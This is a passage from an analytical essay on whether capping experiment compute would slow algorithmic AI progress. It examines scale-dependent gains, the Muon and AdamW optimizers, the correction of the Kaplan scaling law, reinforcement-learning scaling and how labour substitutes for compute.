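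The first version, from November 2025, had a total of 6,930× for the same period, twice the revised total, with 89% from scale-dependent changes. Its extrapolation to 2025 gave 21,400×, with a share of 91%. The share has barely changed, though the totals are clearly sensitive to revision. The revision also leaves more of Ho's 22,000× unexplained, a factor of about 6.5 instead of 3.2. The team suggested that data selection, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations might account for the difference.

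If the share is about right, much of what looked like steady discovery came from training larger models with a few old discoveries. The first version illustrates this with a developer that keeps the same recipe and only adds compute. Its algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

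The weakest step is the extrapolation from small models to large ones. The LSTM runs ended at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the fitted lines by five orders of magnitude. Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, objects that scale-dependence may itself vary with the scale at which it is measured. The fits have tiny statistical errors, but these only measure how closely each line matches the data, so they can't show whether it stays straight at larger scales.

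In a sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues held the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by a quarter in each direction. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case, so that finding is much more robust than any of the totals.

The 352× figure also depends on the choice of LSTM. The team used a plain one-layer LSTM of a type available in 2012 and left out variants from after 2018. (Two layers did worse at these sizes.) This is reasonable for a history of what the transformer replaced, but it doesn't show that networks of this family must scale badly. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a modern descendant called xLSTM reached a lower error than the transformer for the same training compute. Part of the 352× therefore reflects shortcomings of the LSTMs of the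 time, at least some of which researchers later fixed without switching to transformers. Those researchers already knew what transformers could do, so it is hard to say whether they would have made the same improvements without that knowledge.

The paper probably understates scale-dependence in another respect. It counts mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but run only a few of them for each token, as a flat gain of at most 2×. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a formula in which their advantage over ordinary transformers grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that study's estimate as 7× at 10²² FLOP, and cites another study that found 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain grows with compute in both studies, though their estimates of its size differ.

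It is much less certain whether any of this carries over from prediction error to useful abilities. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data or post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which measures progress by test scores, assumes that better methods add the same amount of capability at every scale. It describes how a change in slope would alter the estimates but leaves testing for one to later work. Forethought acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence for reinforcement learning, but considers strong scale-dependence rather likely there, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before rewards can teach it anything, and small models often never do. Ho points out that models became more capable over the year before his essay although training compute grew little. This fits the theory badly, and he thinks better data explains it more easily.

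### Direct tests at two scales

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which considers hardware limits, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at low compute but gives large benefits at high compute. They note that the boundary is gradual and that researchers may well discover a compute-dependent method in small experiments.

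From published results, they estimated gains of 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts models, and classified both as compute-dependent. They classified rotary position encoding and layer normalization, at about 1.7× each, as compute-independent. They also put FlashAttention in this group. It performs the same calculation as ordinary attention (the step in which a transformer compares tokens) but uses the chip's memory better, which saves time without reducing the number of operations.

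The classification does not always follow measured training gains. Sanderson and colleagues classified multi-query attention, which lets parts of the attention step share stored values, as compute-dependent even though its estimated training gain is about 1×, or almost no improvement. They did so largely because it makes running a model much cheaper, which matters more as models grow.

They then tested several methods with nanoGPT, a small open implementation of GPT-2. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured each method's gain by comparing how many steps it took to reach the same error as the baseline.

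| Method | Their classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention, which compares only some pairs of tokens | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
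| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues read the results as support for their framework. The compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model and had almost no effect on the larger one, while the compute-independent methods helped both. They conclude that hardware controls can slow progress but cannot stop it, because compute-independent improvements would continue even if the supply of compute stopped growing.

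The table gives this only weak support. The combined gain of the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it depends on scale strongly, but in the opposite direction. Gains that shrink with scale may not be rare. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps at low compute and hurts at high compute. FlashAttention does not change the mathematics, so its 1.06× gain suggests that a difference of several percent can be noise. The gains for the dependent methods in the larger model also do not match the published errors. Sparse attention reached an error of 3.418 there, against 3.542 for the baseline. By the paper's definition, a method that beats the baseline within the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96 for sparse attention.

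Even if the 3.5× figure is accurate, it is the combined value of three known methods. It shows that a laboratory with little compute can benefit from such methods once, but not that the laboratory would keep discovering new ones. Progress under a long-lasting cap depends on those discoveries.

### The transformer as a test of the argument for caps

Josephson, who coauthored *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, draws a stronger conclusion in his own essay: the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. If so, a cap on experiment compute would block nearly all important algorithmic advances.

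The transformer is the largest of these advances, but it took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original paper used only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so Barnett's example cap of 10²¹ FLOP a month would have allowed 25 such projects each month. The experiments ran on eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100, so a hardware cap would have had to forbid even a single modern data-center chip to prevent them.

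Those experiments also showed, without a run of 10²³ FLOP, that the gain was large enough to make the design worth adopting. Sanderson and colleagues take their estimate of 20× to 50× from the translation results in the same paper. The smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as a rival that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, or 23 times as much. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and did about as well as a system that used 1.2 × 10²¹, or 52 times as much.

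The same translation results provide a rough check on the extrapolation. The fits for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer imply gains of about 90× and 175× at those two budgets, three to four times what the translation results show. I would not expect exact agreement, because the task was different and the competing models were not plain LSTMs, but the order of magnitude is about right.

The case is limited as evidence, partly because Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts and earlier research. Catalogues of scale-dependent improvements also include only those that somebody recognized. They would omit any that researchers tried in small models and dropped because they looked useless.

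### Recognizing a scale-dependent gain early

Josephson points out that the algorithms with the largest gains might look unpromising or even harmful in small models, so researchers could easily have dropped such methods. For example, the new rule for dividing compute between model size and data gives a 1.1× gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise.

Davidson describes a hypothetical technique with a gain of 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× at 10²⁵. If the gain follows a power law, a laboratory under a compute cap would measure 0.66×, 0.85× and 1.1× in tests at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP. The laboratory would drop the technique after the first test if it discards whatever loses to the baseline, but it would notice the upward trend if it plots all three results. The three tests together would use about a ninth of a monthly allowance of 10²¹ FLOP.

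Poor settings can hide such a trend. Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with and without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The model's error was 6.5 with the dropout settings that an earlier study recommended and 5.9 without dropout. On their fitted curve, that difference is equivalent to about eight times the compute, roughly as much as the transformer's whole advantage in small models. One bad setting could therefore give the wrong result when comparing two designs at that size. But tuning small models takes little compute, so a cap on total operations leaves room for it.

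The study by Gundlach and colleagues used little compute, which suggests that compute is not the main obstacle. Its final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip two generations older than the H100. Even at full speed, those chips would have performed less than 3 × 10²⁰ operations. A laboratory under Barnett's example cap could therefore have measured the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers, though it greatly helped the team to know which two designs to compare.

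More compute does make it easier to compare a new method with its predecessor. Forethought argues that as runs grow, a scale-dependent method becomes so much better than its predecessor that researchers notice it even in a clumsy implementation. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, a badly built one might still beat an LSTM by 100× instead of 1,000×. By this argument, large experiments partly replace the judgment researchers need to spot a promising idea from weak evidence. A cap on experiment compute would remove that help, and progress would depend more on skill and luck.

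It is difficult to determine how large the experiments have to be. Josephson discusses Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few runs reach the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal compute-dependent methods without constant frontier runs. This reply supports the importance of compute, but it also implies that useful experiments need far less compute than large developers own. One hundred H100s deliver about 10²³ FLOP in a month. If Josephson is right, a cap would have to be below roughly that level to prevent a company that was looking for scale-dependent improvements from finding most of them.

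### What a cap does if algorithms need scale

The effect of a cap also depends on how algorithms and training compute combine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two simple models. In both, C now stands for capability, A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute.

The conventional model is C = A·T. Doubling the quality of algorithms is as good as doubling training compute, at any scale. The alternative is an extreme form of scale-dependence:

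C = min(A, T)·T

In this model, better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Once A exceeds T, the developer has methods that its training runs are too small to use. If training compute stays fixed, capability then stays at T², however good the algorithms become.

The two models give very different forecasts for a limit on training runs. In an example with arbitrary units, a developer starts with A and T both at 100, and each can grow to 400 unless capped.

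| Policy | A | T | Capability if C = A·T | Capability if C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Only training compute capped | 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Only research capped | 100 | 400 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| No cap | 400 | 400 | 160,000 | 160,000 |

If a government caps only training compute, capability still quadruples in the conventional model, so a government that wants to hold it steady has to restrict research as well. In the alternative model, capability stays the same, and a cap on experiments would have no effect on it until the training cap is lifted. Lifting the training cap is more dangerous in the alternative model, because a fourfold rise in training compute then raises capability sixteenfold, compared with fourfold in the conventional model. A cap on experiments during the pause would reduce that sixteenfold jump.

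Cunningham and colleagues say the LSTM and transformer results show "conclusively" that the conventional model is wrong. That seems too strong for an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, and they do not present the alternative as realistic either. The refinements to the transformer since 2017 still helped at a fixed scale, though only by 1.33×. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up. If so, researchers under a lasting cap might look for methods suited to small runs.

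The truth probably lies between the two models, and even a partial dependence on scale would make limits on training runs last longer. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the scaling results as pre-training progress of about 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. A capability that needs 100 times the compute the law permits would take about eleven years to fit under the limit at the first rate and about five at the second. Better data and post-training could shorten both periods.

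Forethought draws the same conclusion, that a hard limit on training runs leaves less need to restrict research. It adds that a cap on experiments would be most useful, but also hardest to maintain, under policies that let training compute keep growing. In the example, capping research while training compute grows reduces capability from 160,000 to 40,000 in both models. But a company allowed to train ever larger models will increasingly see the advantage of scale-dependent methods, and it can try one in each permitted training run.

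## When results from small experiments hold for large models

Developers choose most new methods based on results from smaller models, because a bad choice in their largest training runs can waste months of work. If those results hold for large models, a cap that rules out large experiments constrains research much less, because researchers can learn what they need from small ones. Some small experiments have accurately predicted how large models behave, while others misled the field for about two years. In several of these failures, researchers later got the right answer from equally small models by designing the experiment more carefully.

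### Extrapolating from a series of small runs

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. To test whether a new optimizer would save compute in a large model, researchers train several small models of increasing size with the old optimizer, giving the larger ones more text, and then train the same series with the new one. They fit a scaling law, a curve relating error to compute, to each series. They use the new optimizer's curve to predict the error at some large amount of compute, and the old optimizer's curve to calculate how much compute it would need to reach the same error. The compute-equivalent gain is the old optimizer's compute divided by the new one's.

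*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, uses this procedure to compare a new optimizer, Muon, with the standard one, AdamW, at five model sizes. The compute figures below are based on the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP for one run |
|---|---|---|
| 399 million | 8.9 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
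| 545 million | 14.0 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 822 million | 20.8 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.1 billion | 28.5 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.5 billion | 38.9 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| All five | | 7.1 × 10²⁰ |

The ten runs for the two optimizers used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, not counting a search for AdamW's best settings. Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.24 billion of its parameters for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. That took about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP. Training Moonlight again with AdamW, to compare the optimizers at full size, would have taken 54 times as much compute as the ten small runs. Under Barnett's example cap of 10²¹ FLOP a month, the small runs would take six weeks, and training a second Moonlight would take more than six years.

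The fitted curves are:

error with Muon = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

error with AdamW = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

The fitted curves for Muon and AdamW give realistic errors if compute, C, is in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). Liu and colleagues conclude that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's compute, a gain of 1.9×. But Muon's exponent is slightly smaller, so the curves slowly converge. They imply a gain of about 2× for the largest model in the series, 1.6× at Moonlight's compute and 1.4× at 10²⁵ FLOP. The last figure is very unreliable because the published exponents have only three decimals, and rounding alone could put it anywhere between 1.1× and 1.7×.

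Extrapolated gains are unreliable because the scaling curves are so flat. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in error corresponds to a 40% difference in compute. Small runs can therefore show fairly reliably which of two methods is better at the sizes tested, but they give only a rough estimate of the gain at a much larger scale.

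### Carrying settings across sizes

This kind of comparison is fair only if every model trains with good settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and searching for it at full size would use the compute that small runs are meant to save. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, provides rules for converting settings from one model size to another.

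muP's rules depend on a model's width, the number of units in each layer. At each step, AdamW changes every parameter by roughly the same amount, which is set by the learning rate. A unit with n inputs adds up n changes, most of which push its output in the same direction, so the output changes by about n times the learning rate. If researchers double the width and keep the learning rate, the outputs change twice as much at each step, and training can become unstable. muP keeps the change in each layer's output the same at every width. For AdamW, it does this by dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by the factor by which the width has grown.

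Suppose a researcher finds that the best learning rate at a width of 256 is 0.004 and wants to train a model with a width of 4,096. The width grows 16-fold, so AdamW's learning rate is divided by 16, which gives 0.00025. Other optimizers need other rules. For Moonshot's version of Muon, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives that the learning rate should be divided by the square root of the growth in width, which here gives 0.001. In either case, the researcher searches for the best learning rate only in the small model.

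*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) recounts the best-known success of muP, in which researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used the converted settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The search used 7% as much compute as the full pre-training run. But muP does not guarantee that batch size (how much text the model processes before each adjustment), training duration or architecture choices carry over. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that muP helps mainly early in training, and that later stages also need changes to weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Qiu and colleagues add that muP may set the learning rate too high when width grows more than tenfold.

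### Muon, from a speedrun to large models

Muon is the clearest example of a method that researchers found in very small models and developers later used in very large ones. It comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100s. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the contest started from a recipe by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes in early 2024. By January 2025, contestants had cut the time to three minutes. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026, and *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes how AI agents now set records in one branch of the contest. At 40% utilization, a 45-minute run uses about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and an 81-second run about 2.6 × 10¹⁷. Each month,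 a laboratory under the example cap could do well over a hundred 45-minute runs or about 3,800 81-second runs.

Muon updates the parameters of a layer together, as a matrix, whereas AdamW treats each parameter separately. Muon averages the recent adjustments computed from the model's errors, which usually gives a matrix dominated by a few directions. It then replaces that matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, which has equal strength in every direction, so the model also learns along directions that the dominant ones would otherwise outweigh. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimizer gets over 30% more out of each training example, and it made the speedrun record of the time 1.35 times faster.

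When Moonshot tried Muon on larger models and more text, most of this advantage disappeared. Liu and colleagues noticed that the parameters and the layers' outputs kept growing, beyond the range in which the chips' 16-bit numbers are precise. To test whether weight decay would help, they trained a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount of text for that size. Plain Muon learned fastest at first but then lost its lead. Muon with weight decay finished with a lower error than plain Muon or AdamW. Each of these runs took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, half a month's allowance under the example cap. Liu and colleagues also found that Muon's adjustments were too small for some matrices and too large for others, depending on their shape, and corrected this after tests on a model of the same size.

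Muon failed to carry over from the speedrun, but Moonshot found the cause and a fix using models with fewer than a billion parameters. For the decisive test, an unusually long run mattered more than a large model.

Moonshot then confirmed the result at a scale far above the example cap. It trained a version of Moonlight with AdamW instead of Muon for 1.2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, and compared it with Moonlight at the same point in training. The Muon version scored 37.2% on a programming test and 19.8% on a mathematics test, while the AdamW version scored 29.3% and 16.1%. The two were almost equal on a broad knowledge test, and the AdamW version was ahead on one reasoning test. Other developers soon adopted Muon. The blogger varunneal lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 among models trained with it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-5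 and DeepSeek-V4.

Muon is famous because it worked, but the speedrun has produced many other tricks that developers may have tried and dropped. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* notes that the speedrun does not capture effects that depend on scale. Some of the other tricks do carry over at least a little beyond the speedrun. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy credits it with many recent improvements in his nanochat project, which can now match the original GPT-2 after three hours of training on eight H100s.

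### Disagreement about Muon's gain in larger models

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) doubted the large speedups reported for new optimizers. They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and tuned each one's settings separately. They found that many earlier papers had used a poorly tuned AdamW as the baseline. In a common recipe for models of about 100 million parameters, a better learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast, matching the speedup claimed for many new optimizers. The best optimizers were at most 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to 16 runs and used it to predict that the optimizer Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

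If that prediction is right, the speedrun was a poor guide. But Qiu and colleagues repeated much of the experiment in models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found a steady gain of about 1.4×. They scaled the learning rate with muP and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. When they kept the small model's settings instead, the gain vanished quickly as the models grew. When they scaled the settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1×.

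This probably explains much of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues concluded from their smaller models that only Muon's learning rate needed to change with size, so they kept its weight decay fixed. According to Qiu and colleagues, a fixed weight decay happens to suit AdamW but can be far from the best choice for Muon. Wen and colleagues did compare their predicted settings for 1.2 billion parameters with a full search and found them nearly optimal, but they ran this check only for AdamW. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. In its experiments, the original Muon got worse as models grew, while a later variant, D-Muon, performed consistently.

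The size of Muon's gain over AdamW is still unclear. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) found that Muon needs about half of AdamW's compute and that the saving grows slightly with model size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), which tested models with up to 4 billion parameters, found that Muon needs only 10% to 15% less training text.

Tests at a larger scale favour Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Nvidia that used up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than eight times what a 7-billion-parameter model needs in the case where Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do worse than AdamW. Muon reached a lower training error than AdamW in these experiments. They do not strictly refute the prediction, because they used mixture-of-experts models and Wen and colleagues used ordinary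 ones. But a laboratory that had trusted the prediction would have dropped an optimizer that several leading developers now use. Under the example cap, checking the prediction with a single run of 5 × 10²² FLOP would take more than four years.

Small experiments can also understate a gain. Qiu and colleagues used batches of 0.12 million tokens, whereas Khona and colleagues used batches of up to 100 million. Developers with many chips prefer large batches because they let more chips work in parallel. AdamW gets worse at such sizes while Muon remains stable, so Qiu and colleagues regard their 1.4× gain as a lower bound.

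The gain also depends on what researchers measure. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data. But AdamW won on language when measured by training time, because a standard implementation of Muon spent more than half of that time calculating the adjustments. This overhead can change greatly with scale. *Dion* (2025) estimated that on a model the size of Llama 3 405B, Muon would add 278 days of computing if chips repeated one another's work, as they did in the software of the time. If the work were perfectly divided, the overhead would be about 0.5%. The estimate requires only the sizes of the matrices and the number of steps, so it can be made without training a model of that size. Khona and colleagues have since written software that gives each chip whole layers to handle and hides much of the communication between chips.

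### The Kaplan scaling law and its correction

The most damaging known failure of extrapolation concerns how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. The best number of parameters grows as C^a, where C is training compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a was 0.88 in experiments on small models, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found 0.50. With 100 times more compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model 29 times larger and only 3.5 times more text, while 0.50 implies ten times more of each. Developers followed Kaplan's result for about two years and trained models that were too large for the amount of text they used.

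*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected one thing at a time to find the cause.

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | 0.835 |
| Also counting the compute of the model's final layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.571 |
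| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 |

Leaving out the final layer matters most in tiny models, where that layer can account for about 90% of the compute. Kaplan and colleagues had also fixed the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises slowly, at about 1.6 billion tokens. That is more text than the smallest models should have trained on in total. Both errors lowered the estimated best model size for small amounts of compute and had less effect for larger amounts, so the best size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

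Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on Kaplan and colleagues' choice to leave embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings convert tokens into numbers and make up a large part of a small model. Pearce and Song trained five models with only 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. They did not identify the problem with the warmup, which may be why they reproduced Kaplan's corrected figure of 0.73 and not the original 0.88.

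Both papers therefore recovered Chinchilla's rule from small models. Porian and colleagues used 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for their experiment and another 2 × 10²⁰ to tune the optimizer. They fitted runs of up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and used the fit to predict the best size for a model trained with Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 23,000 times the compute of the largest run. The prediction was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. A laboratory under the example cap could have done all of this in under two weeks.

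Researchers under a compute cap would have had more trouble knowing that Kaplan's rule was wrong. Pearce and Song already knew the right answer, as did Porian et al., so they could stop looking for errors once they had reached it. Porian et al. note that every problem they found becomes less serious as models grow. The final layer's share of the compute shrinks, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of training, and performance depends less on exact settings. With enough compute, researchers can get the right answer even from a careless experiment, so under a cap an error like Kaplan's might have survived much longer.

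### Benefits and faults that small tests miss

Sometimes a small experiment is accurate but measures the wrong thing. To generate text, a transformer stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has processed. Its attention heads compare tokens in parallel, and each head has its own set of keys and values. In multi-query attention, all heads share one set. Sharing made training worse in the small models that Sanderson and colleagues tested, so a researcher looking only at training error would have dropped it.

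Multi-query attention, in which all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, saves memory when the model runs. The saving grows with the size of the model and the length of the text. Without sharing, a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer of 64 numbers each needs about 37 megabytes to store the keys and values for 1,000 tokens in 16-bit numbers, too little to matter. A model with 96 layers and 96 heads per layer of 128 numbers each needs about 470 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, roughly six times the memory of an H100. Sharing one set reduces that to 5 gigabytes. Researchers can calculate this saving without an experiment, but they still have to find out whether a large model loses much quality. Many choose a compromise in which groups of heads share a set, as Khona and colleagues did in all their models.

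Instability is harder to calculate in advance. Khona and colleagues also tested SOAP, an optimizer related to Muon that adapts its adjustments to recent patterns in the errors. To save time, the standard version updates its record of these patterns only every ten steps or so. This caused sudden jumps in the error in a model with 621 million parameters, but training recovered. In a model with 8 billion parameters, training broke down. Updating the record at every step and including the current step's data fixed the problem.

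The smaller model did show a warning sign, which a careful researcher might have followed up. The breakdown also came early. Training an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per billion tokens, so a laboratory with 10²¹ FLOP could train one on the first 20 billion tokens. That may be enough to catch a fault of this kind, but it would not catch one that develops over trillions of tokens.

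Small models are least useful for predicting abilities they do not have. Porian and colleagues acknowledge that most abilities to perform a task without specific training, or after seeing a few examples, do not appear at the sizes they studied. They call predicting such abilities from small models an open problem, though the model-ladder study did predict some test scores from smaller models. Prediction error is also an imperfect guide to test scores, even when both are available. In the 1.2-billion-parameter models that Wen and colleagues trained on the most text, Muon had lower error than AdamW but a slightly lower average test score, 67.0 against 67.2. In the larger of Nvidia's two models, Muon raised the average programming score from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the average mathematics score from 84.0 to 80.8.

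### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds at a task some of the time, which limits how small an experiment can be. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the largest published study of how its results scale, most of it on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. The work took more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. They described progress with a curve that levels off:

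R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems solved after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited training, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Under this formula, a short test can lead researchers to pick the wrong method. For example, two methods might both start at 30% with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 52% and reaches half of its gain after 2,000 chip-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 61% and reaches half of its gain after 4,000 chip-hours.

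| Chip-hours | Ceiling of 52% | Ceiling of 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.3% | 36.2% |
| 2,000 | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| 16,000 | 49.6% | 54.8% |

The numbers in this example are invented, but Khatri and colleagues found real methods that looked better with little compute and were worse with more. One change, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changes to how the training averages or normalizes rewards mostly affected how fast the model learned and barely changed the ceiling.

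A researcher who fits the curve can find the better method before the two lines cross. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the rest, up to 100,000. They did the same for a larger mixture-of-experts model, extending a fit from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These extrapolations cover only a factor of two or three in compute, within a single run that uses the same model and data throughout. They do not show that a method that works best in an 8-billion-parameter model will work best in one a hundred times larger.

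Some evidence on extrapolation across larger ranges comes from game-playing models rather than language models. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained models at Google DeepMind to play two computer games and predicted results for runs with up to 100 times more compute. Their predictions were much better when they measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, than with average scores. In one game, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, so simple extrapolation may be unreliable.

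These experiments also need much more compute than the optimizer experiments. Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GB200-hours out of most fits because early results were too erratic, and some methods became unstable after about 4,000 hours. Five H100s, Barnett's example of a hardware cap, would take about a month to do the equivalent of 1,500 GB200-hours of work, and eleven months to complete one of the 16,000-hour runs in which the team removed a single component. Such tests might need less compute with smaller models, but nobody has yet shown that the results would hold for larger ones.

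### Which improvements small runs can settle

The table below sorts improvements by the least demanding test that has given a reliable answer.

| Kind of improvement | Sufficient test | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide compute between model size and text | Series of small, well-tuned runs | About 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Learning rates and similar settings | Search on a small model, then conversion with muP | 7% of the full run in the GPT-3 case |
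| A moderately better optimizer or component | Two series of small runs, with settings adjusted for size | About 10²¹ FLOP |
| Lower memory use when the model runs | Calculation, plus a check on quality | Little for the calculation |
| Stability of training | Runs with billions of parameters, long enough for faults to appear | 10²¹ FLOP or more |
| Better reinforcement learning | Long runs on a model that already succeeds sometimes | Thousands of GB200-hours per method |
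| Abilities that small models lack | Training a model large enough to have them | No reliable small test |

The top of the table includes much of what researchers have traditionally meant by algorithmic progress in pre-training. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP a month would slow this work by limiting how many ideas a laboratory can test, but most individual tests would still be possible. A government would have to set the cap well below what one H100 can do in a month to prevent those tests. Scale-dependent improvements to pre-training also belong near the top if a series of runs shows the difference in slope, as it did for the transformer.

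A cap of the same size would do much more to hold back reinforcement learning and work on abilities that appear only in large models. At 10²³ FLOP a month, about the output of 100 H100s, the cap would lose most of that effect too. A laboratory could then repeat Nvidia's largest comparison of optimizers every month, and could run the 16,000-hour tests of Khatri and colleagues at a rate of nearly two a month. But it could not check a method at 10²⁵ FLOP or more before using it in a model of that size. It would have to accept some risk that the method fails at that scale, or wait to test it in a permitted training run.

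## Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

A laboratory that loses experiment compute keeps its researchers, and it can add more by hiring people or running AI systems that do research. With more labour, it can spend more time choosing which ideas to test, design better small experiments and stop failing runs sooner. If researchers can learn most of what they would have learned from the lost experiments this way, a cap on experiment compute does little to constrain algorithmic research. Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another, but for AI research, estimates of its main parameter support opposite conclusions.

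### A formula for labour and compute

Let L be research labour, K experiment compute and R the research effort that the two produce together:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K, L and R all equal 1 today, so R = 0.5 means research runs at half its present pace. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, R is the average of K and L, and extra labour makes up for lost compute one for one. If ρ is a very large negative number, R is close to whichever input is smaller, and extra labour is useless to a laboratory that is short of compute. The inputs are substitutes if ρ is above 0 and complements if it is below. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes R = √(K × L), a Cobb-Douglas function.

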